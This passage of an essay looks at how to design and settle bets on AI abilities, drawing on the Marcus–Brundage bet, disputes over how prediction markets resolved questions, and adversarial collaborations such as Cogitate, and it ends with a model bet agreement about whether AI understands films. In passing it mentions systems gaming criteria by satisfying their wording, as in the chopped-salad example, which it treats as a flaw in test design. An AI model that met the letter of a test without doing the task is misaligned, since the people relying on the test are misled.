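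After that discussion, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to proofs that use only results already in formal libraries, or that a system can trace back to such libraries by reading no more than N further pages, with N to be announced. The system must convert 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. These limits made each paper easier to convert and narrowed a claim about all of mathematics to one that somebody can test.

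AI has since done something that looks harder. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, as given in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model produced the proposed proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. If that account is right, AI can formalise at least one very difficult proof.

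That's strong evidence of ability but doesn't settle the item. OpenAI picked the proof, and another OpenAI model had written it, whereas the bet is about papers by mathematicians, who leave out whatever their colleagues will find obvious. It is also only one proof, and the bet calls for 20 from different fields. If the suggested budget covers the whole task, it allows $50,000 of computing and half a week of human work per paper. Running the 20 papers would be a fairly cheap test because the proof checker would do most of the marking, though a mathematician would still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

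The two sides have no official score. Marcus (2025) forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. Twelve months later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted this as correct and added that perhaps no system had solved any. Marcus is one of the two people who wrote the terms, so his uncertainty about whether the score is zero or as high as four suggests that the judges will have a lot to decide.

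On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the criteria in the bet, which he evidently still regards as the standard to meet.

### When the wording and the question come apart

Prediction markets resolve thousands of questions a month, so they have produced many more cases that are hard to judge than a few private bets could. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects some of the best-known disputes.

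Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn military clothing since the war began, and traders on the site Polymarket bet more than $100 million on when he would wear a suit. He then appeared in a jacket that only some news organisations called a suit. A menswear expert said it met the technical definition, but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. The voters who decide such cases changed sides several times before the market resolved no.

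In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela, captured its president and announced that the United States would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and ruled that the operation didn't qualify. Many traders had presumably bet on the headline without thinking much about the definition. Someone who bet that AI can cook could similarly lose over a clause about preparation time, even if the robot made a good dinner.

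Sources can be wrong too. The rival site Kalshi promised to settle a market on the size of the Oscars audience using the figure in a major newspaper. The New York Times published a preliminary number without labelling it as such, then a higher one the next day, and Kalshi paid out on the first. Polymarket relied on an institute's maps of the war in Ukraine to settle another market. Someone at the institute briefly marked a town as captured by Russia when it wasn't, and Polymarket paid the people who had bet on its capture. A question that resolves on the first credible report of an AI success would have the same weakness, especially if the report comes from the company that built the system.

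A Kalshi staff member decides such cases, while Polymarket leaves them to a vote among holders of a digital currency. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their currency to the winners, so each voter tries to vote with the majority, which usually means voting for the truth. This system failed over a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine. Holders of "yes" bets pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away, and won although there was no final agreement.

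These failures are rare on Polymarket, which resolves about 1,000 markets a month, and Kalshi, which resolves about 5,000. Most of the famous disputes come from unintentional gaps in the rules. But most questions on these sites are about sports results and other events that are easy to recognise, so disputes may be more common for questions that use words like "competent".

The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* will resolve a set of Marcus's forecasts by "general consensus" and has promised not to bet on them. He thinks fuzzy criteria can come closer to the right answer than precise ones, and that using them is acceptable because the traders are playing for points. Losing traders would probably object more if real money were at stake.

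### Who moves the goalposts

Optimists often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. In Alexander's version, people keep naming things that AI will never do without "real understanding", and AI keeps doing them by matching deeper and deeper patterns. He suspects that "real understanding" is just our name for matching patterns as deep as the ones people use.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet with Vitor but argues that the win showed little. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar scenes. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. The model failed four times in a row.

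Alexander and Marcus hardly disagree about the facts. Alexander reports that the model also failed on a harder prompt of his own, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. A reader of Astral Codex Ten tried slightly altered versions of two scenes that Marcus had criticised in 2022, and the model drew both, so memorised prompts can't be the whole explanation. They dispute whether the model's performance amounts to having "mastered" the skill, a word that Alexander used in his 2025 account of the bet but that wasn't in the conditions for winning it.

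It seems fair to ask whether a sceptic raised the objection before the machine passed. Marcus did so in June 2022, the month of the bet, when he wrote that what mattered was the general problem, not specific strings of words. Critics of the Winograd schemas also warned about that test years before AI beat it, so neither objection was made up afterwards. But a sceptic who can always find a harder prompt never has to concede, so the objection is worth more if it comes with a test that the sceptic would accept. Marcus partly did this by predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

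Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a different charge, that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The charge is partly unfair, because he and Brundage published the tasks 20 months before Huang's announcement. But the standard did rise, since in 2022 Musk would have needed only three tasks out of five to win, and none of the five required a Nobel-calibre discovery.

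The bet is also logically flawed as a definition of general intelligence, because Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of it, but not that a system limited to seven would lack it. Alexander foresaw this problem in a remark reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage* page. He said Marcus could claim victory over the optimists if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery but couldn't quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, even though Marcus's public statements had made AI sound like mostly hype. Alexander blamed Brundage for accepting such terms rather than Marcus for seeking them.

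Optimists also change the criteria for success. Alexander counted a robot in a hat as a farmer, which gave him the third picture he needed to win his bet. Huang didn't define AGI, so nobody could check whether it had arrived.

### What went with a clean result

| Bet | Who supplies the material | Who decides | Main dispute so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The bettors, three years ahead | The bettors, then Gwern | How strictly to grade |
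| Olympiad | Outsiders, just before the test | The bettors | Which date counts |
| Turing test | Judges, during the interviews | Three judges | None |
| Ten tasks | Not specified | A panel still to be agreed | What the tasks require |

Two bets that differ in almost every respect can't establish which features make a bet work, but their results fit some simple explanations. The Olympiad problems were new and came from people with no interest in the bet, and nobody seriously suggested that the models had memorised them. The image prompts were old and public, which became the main reason for discounting that result. The image bet had a named referee, who settled it as soon as it was due. The argument in 2022 arose because one bettor altered the prompts and judged for himself that he had won.

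A wide margin between the system's performance and the pass mark does more to make a bet easy to settle than careful wording does. In 2022 and 2024, the image models were close to the pass mark, so the verdict depended on the colour of a ball or the position of a bell. The people who write the terms can't arrange a wide margin in advance, but they can expect trouble settling the bet if the system performs close to the pass mark.

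Both results also favoured the side that expected faster progress, which has an easier case to prove because it only has to produce a success. If the bet between Marcus and Brundage ends with six tasks done and two that nobody has seriously attempted, the panel will have to decide whether AI could have done those two for $1 million each.

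## What opponents need to agree on before the test

Scientists with rival theories, like people who bet on AI, can usually find a reason why an unwelcome result doesn't count. Some have tried adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and write down beforehand what its possible results would mean.

### Kahneman's rules

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to a disagreement with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman. He designed an experiment and got her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she explained within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. She then designed a test of his view, and when the result went against him, he explained it away too.

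Kahneman used the phrase "15 IQ point benefit" to describe how much easier people find it to explain away a result once they have seen it. Beforehand, they have to reason from their theory to an outcome it doesn't predict, which is hard. Afterwards, they only have to alter the theory slightly to fit the outcome.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried a more formal version. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how people judge Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, as long as the wording was clear. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean all the bank tellers plus all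 the feminists, so he proposed "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake. Mellers, whom both trusted, acted as arbiter and collected the data.

In the first experiment, one group guessed that 25 of the 100 women were bank tellers, while the groups that saw either of the longer descriptions guessed 40. That favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then chose a follow-up without the unrelated extra question, and the mistake vanished with his wording but not with the plain "and". Kahneman chose another with several extra questions, and it came back. Both men had made a wrong prediction, and they still disagreed about why the extra questions mattered. (A later replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, supported Kahneman's side on Linda.)

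The three published rules for others to use. The most useful ones for a test of AI are these:

- Both sides say which results would change their minds, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret a result they don't expect. The arbiter keeps the record.
- They accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
- The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
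- Everyone works to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

A bet can't follow the second rule completely, since somebody has to get the money. But the two sides can let the first test decide the bet and still agree to run one follow-up each.

### Two theories of consciousness

Cogitate, a much larger collaboration, compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we are conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

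*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a test of the two theories. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers preregistered (recorded before the study) three predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Neutral teams then measured brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds each.

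Both theories got an important prediction wrong. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. The researchers found only the first burst, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Integrated information theory predicts that certain areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as the picture is visible, but they didn't.

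Supporters of both theories quickly offered explanations for the results, as Kahneman had warned the project's leaders they would. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, suggested that the study had sampled too little of the brain to detect the synchrony. That is plausible, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, suspected that people's minds had wandered before the picture disappeared. He also thought that the other theory had faced easier tests.

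The project's researchers had agreed how to judge each prediction, but not how to combine the judgements into a verdict. When they presented the results in New York, a chart showed successful predictions in green and failed ones in red. Integrated information theory had more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won, although the project's leaders insisted that nobody had. Ferrante and colleagues leave readers to weigh the evidence themselves and call for a formal method of combining it. Two people betting on what an AI can do need to agree on such a method before the test starts.

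(The same evening did settle a 25-year-old bet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded to the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists had not yet pinned down the brain activity that goes with consciousness. That question didn't require anyone to add up a score.)

Outsiders objected that the study had tested the wrong things. The New York Times (2025) reports that one reviewer, Hakwan Lau, doubted that it tested the theories "in a meaningful way", and that 124 experts signed a letter criticising both the study and integrated information theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that other theories share some of the failed predictions, so the experiment can't tell those theories apart. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration, describes a drawback of designing tests jointly. Opponents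 who need a test on which every theory makes a prediction may settle on a side issue that nobody feels strongly about. For example, an optimist and a sceptic about whether AI understands films could easily agree to ask it which character smokes, but the answer wouldn't show whether it understands the characters' motives.

### Finding the question that matters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts, and estimated the risk again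 for each possible answer.

Neither group moved far towards the other. Resolving even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Part of the disagreement seems to be about timing, which no event before 2030 can do much to settle. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

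If neither side would change its view much whatever the result, they should look for another question. This is useful to learn before paying for a test, though it may seem disappointing.

### Exact rules or trusted judges

Exact rules let both sides know beforehand what counts as a pass, but a system can satisfy the wording without doing what anyone meant, as when a robot makes 20 chopped salads to pass a cooking test. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that gaming of resolution criteria is a constant problem on forecasting sites. Judges with discretion can reject the salads, but then nobody knows beforehand what else they will reject.

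Uncertainty about the judges affects what a bet is worth. Suppose an optimist is 90 percent sure that AI will be able to do a task, and expects the judges to get the answer right 80 percent of the time. Her chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she declines a bet that needs an 80 percent chance of winning to break even, the sceptic may think she is losing faith in AI, when she is declining because she doubts the judges.

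| Arrangement | Where it works best | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Results that a count or a proof checker can settle | The system meets only the wording, or something happens that the rules don't cover |
| Panel with discretion | Tasks that are hard to describe beforehand, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay | The result depends on the judges' tastes |
| Fixed rules, with a panel for exceptions | Tests on films, novels and kitchens | The loser calls everything an exception |

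The third arrangement seems best for most of the claims, provided the terms list what the panel may decide. The terms might let the panel rule on cheating, broken procedures and cases the rules don't mention, but not change the pass mark.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, set different terms for judging different predictions. For a prediction that AI will write a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal, they fix the computing budget at $100,000 and name the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge. For a conversation with a dolphin or whale, one way to succeed is on an "I-know-it-when-I-see-it basis". Naming Litt makes the standard much clearer, but the prediction runs until the end of 2029, and by then he may be busy or have changed his mind about what counts as good.

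A panel therefore needs reserve judges. Each side can choose one judge, and the two sides can agree on a third, as Kurzweil and Kapor did. Before appointing anyone, they could ask the candidates to rule on ten invented borderline results. If two candidates disagree on six of the ten, either the terms are too vague or the candidates have very different standards.

Some forecasters have proposed a standing "resolution council", which would give its best estimate when no published source can settle a question such as how much of the world's work AI has automated. The same people would decide many cases, so their earlier rulings would make later ones easier to predict. However, someone would have to pay them between disputes, and on some questions they would know no more than anyone else.

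AI models are cheaper referees than people. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on one model to settle each of their 1,499 forecasting questions, and a different model to break the tie on the 131 where the agents disagreed. An expert working by hand needed 13 minutes per question. The system was weakest at noticing that a question couldn't be settled. In a sample of 100, the expert found three such questions and the system caught one. Without the tiebreaker, the system would have declared none of the 1,499 void. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be better, but it would be risky to let a model decide alone whether the terms cover a case. A model also shouldn't judge a system made by the same company.

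Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra used two models to help score ten predictions, including one that AI could organise a child's birthday party. One model scored this as having probably happened without being documented, and the other scored it as not having happened. Cotra called the result unclear, because an AI might manage it only with more effort and money than a party is worth. The original prediction set no exact budget.

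### Drafting the terms

In an invented example, Ruth Hale thinks that AI can understand a new mainstream film, and Peter Novak doubts it. They first write down how much each possible test result would change their minds.

| | Hale | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true | 85% | 20% |
| Chance that the system will pass | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that the claim is true if it passes | 92% | 50% |
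| Chance that the claim is true if it fails | 57% | 7% |

The last row follows from the other three, because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely they think that result is. For Novak, 0.20 = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × *x*, so *x*, his estimate after a failure, should be about 0.07. If he said that a pass would raise his estimate to 50 percent but a failure would leave it at 20 percent, he would contradict himself.

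Hale's and Novak's estimates are 65 percentage points apart. A pass would reduce the gap to 42 points and a failure would reduce it to 50, so the test is worth running. If Novak had written 20 percent in every row, Hale would know that no result would change Novak's estimate and that the test wasn't worth running.

They also write down the reasons they might later give for rejecting the result. Hale might blame a poor video file, and Novak might say that the graders were too kind. They can prevent both problems now by checking the file and mixing in answers of known quality. It also helps to invent a few complete sets of results and have each side write its reaction. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) similarly simulated the results that each of three theories of consciousness predicts. Their protocol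 can change only if both laboratories and the leading supporters of all three theories agree.

Next, Hale and Novak try the draft test on an older film, with a current AI system and ten ordinary viewers. They treat each viewer as if they were the system, comparing them with the average of the other nine. If four of the ten fail, the pass mark requires more than ordinary understanding. If the AI passes but Novak feels sure that it hasn't understood the film, he has to say what the test missed while he can still add it.

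Then each of them looks for results that would be wrong under the draft.

| Wrong result | Repair |
|---|---|
| The system passes by answering "guilt, love or fear" to every question about motives | Each answer must commit to one main reading, in at most 100 words |
| It passes because the lot picks sequels, whose characters it already knows | Leave out sequels, and say openly that the test doesn't cover them |
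| It fails because a safety filter blocks answers about a murder | The referee rewords the question once, then uses a spare, up to twice per film |
| It fails on a film that the viewers couldn't follow either | Replace any film on which the viewers average less than 28 out of 40 |

Hale should look hardest for ways the AI could fail unfairly, and Novak for ways it could pass without deserving to, because each has the stronger motive to find them. They can also ask several AI models to apply the draft to invented results. Where the models disagree, the wording probably needs revising.

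The remaining terms are mostly practical, but they can decide who wins. One is what happens if nobody runs the test. If Novak wins by default, he has a reason to delay it. If the panel has to guess how the system would have done, Hale may prefer the guess to a test. It is safer to return the money and penalize anyone who causes the delay.

### A model agreement for the film claim

All the people and organisations here are invented. The attached protocol is the one described earlier for a single film, without the parts about jokes and summaries and with the four repairs added.

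1. **Claim.** An AI system can watch a new mainstream film and tell accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are.
2. **Stakes.** Ruth Hale says that the claim is true and stakes $5,500. Peter Novak says that it is false and stakes $4,500. The referee holds the money, and the winner gets all of it.
3. **System.** By 1 March 2027, Hale names one dated version of a model that anyone can rent and that accepts video with sound. It works without web search or human help. If its maker withdraws it, Hale may substitute another version released by that date.
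4. **Films.** On 1 March, the referee lists the feature films due for wide release in American cinemas in April and May 2027, except sequels, remakes, adaptations and films that have already had a public screening. A lot decides their order. The first five that pass the checks for newness count.
5. **Test.** Each film has 40 questions, 12 of which depend on something that nobody says aloud. Ten viewers answer the same questions as the system, and five graders mark all the answers blind.
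6. **Result.** Hale wins if the system's total is no more than ten points below the viewers' average on all 200 questions and no more than five below it on the 60 visual ones, and if it is never more than eight below on a single film. Otherwise Novak wins.
7. **Budget.** The Alder Trust pays up to $60,000, with $10,000 for each film and $10,000 for computing, rehearsals and the panel. It has no say in the test.
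8. **Judges.** Joan Birch, a retired examinations officer, is the referee. The panel consists of Maria Costa, a film lecturer chosen by Hale, David Pugh, a lawyer chosen by Novak, and Karl Weber, a statistician chosen by both. Ellen Frost, a retired judge, replaces anyone who drops out. None of them works for an AI company or has bet on the result.
9. **Appeals.** Either side may appeal within 14 days of the results. The panel decides by majority within 30 days, and only on cheating, breaches of the protocol and cases that it doesn't cover. It may order a replacement film but may not change the pass mark or re-mark answers.
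10. **Deadline.** Birch reports the results by 31 December 2027. If five films aren't finished by then, both sides get their money back and publish a joint statement that the claim is untested. A side that caused this by withdrawing or obstructing the test loses its stake.
11. **Publication.** Birch publishes the questions, answers, marks and the two sides' forecasts. Each side may add 500 words.

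Novak gives the system a 30 percent chance of passing and Hale gives it 80 percent, so the stakes are set to be fair at the midpoint, 55 percent. By their own estimates, each expects to gain $2,500.

Clause 6 allows for bad luck. If the viewers average 170 out of 200, a system that is as good as they are passes about 95 percent of the time. A system that gets 80 percent of the questions right, rather than the viewers' 85, passes a little under half the time, and one that gets 75 percent passes about one time in 20. These figures assume that the system's answers are independent of each other. Novak should sign only if he accepts that he could lose to a system slightly worse than the viewers. Five films are too few to show how often the system would fail on others, so a win for Hale wouldn't establish that it is reliable.

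### Who pays, who chooses and who refuses

The test costs six times as much as the bet is worth, so the money will probably have to come from outside. The Templeton World Charity Foundation started the collaborations on consciousness. If one of the opponents funded the test instead, that side could end it by stopping payment when early results looked bad.

Neither side should choose the cases alone. According to Quanta Magazine, Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments on consciousness and found that an experiment's design largely predicted which theory its results would support. Kahneman thinks researchers are not fully aware of this bias, because they pick the experiments that seem promising to them. An optimist about AI, asked to suggest good films for a test, would probably also pick ones that favor their view without fully realizing it.

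Some people will refuse any test. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two critics who were his friends, and they turned him down, one because a controversy would be more interesting. When he worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist with opposing views on expert intuition, people in both camps objected. A well-known sceptic has readers who expect scepticism, so they would risk more than $4,500 by signing.

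A developer has a different reason to refuse. It can publish its successes and keep quiet about its failures, but it would lose that choice in an independent test with a fixed pass mark. Hale and Novak avoid this problem by using a model that anyone can rent. People who want to test a robot usually need its maker's help. If the maker refuses, the cooking claim remains untested, but the refusal doesn't show that the robot can't cook, since the company may have reasons unrelated to the robot's ability.

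Someone who expects a refusal can still complete the agreement, sign it and publish it with an offer to negotiate. The other side then has to object to a particular clause or decline without giving a reason, and readers can judge either response. Those readers may be the more important audience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that even a successful collaboration of this kind is likely to persuade outsiders rather than the opponents.
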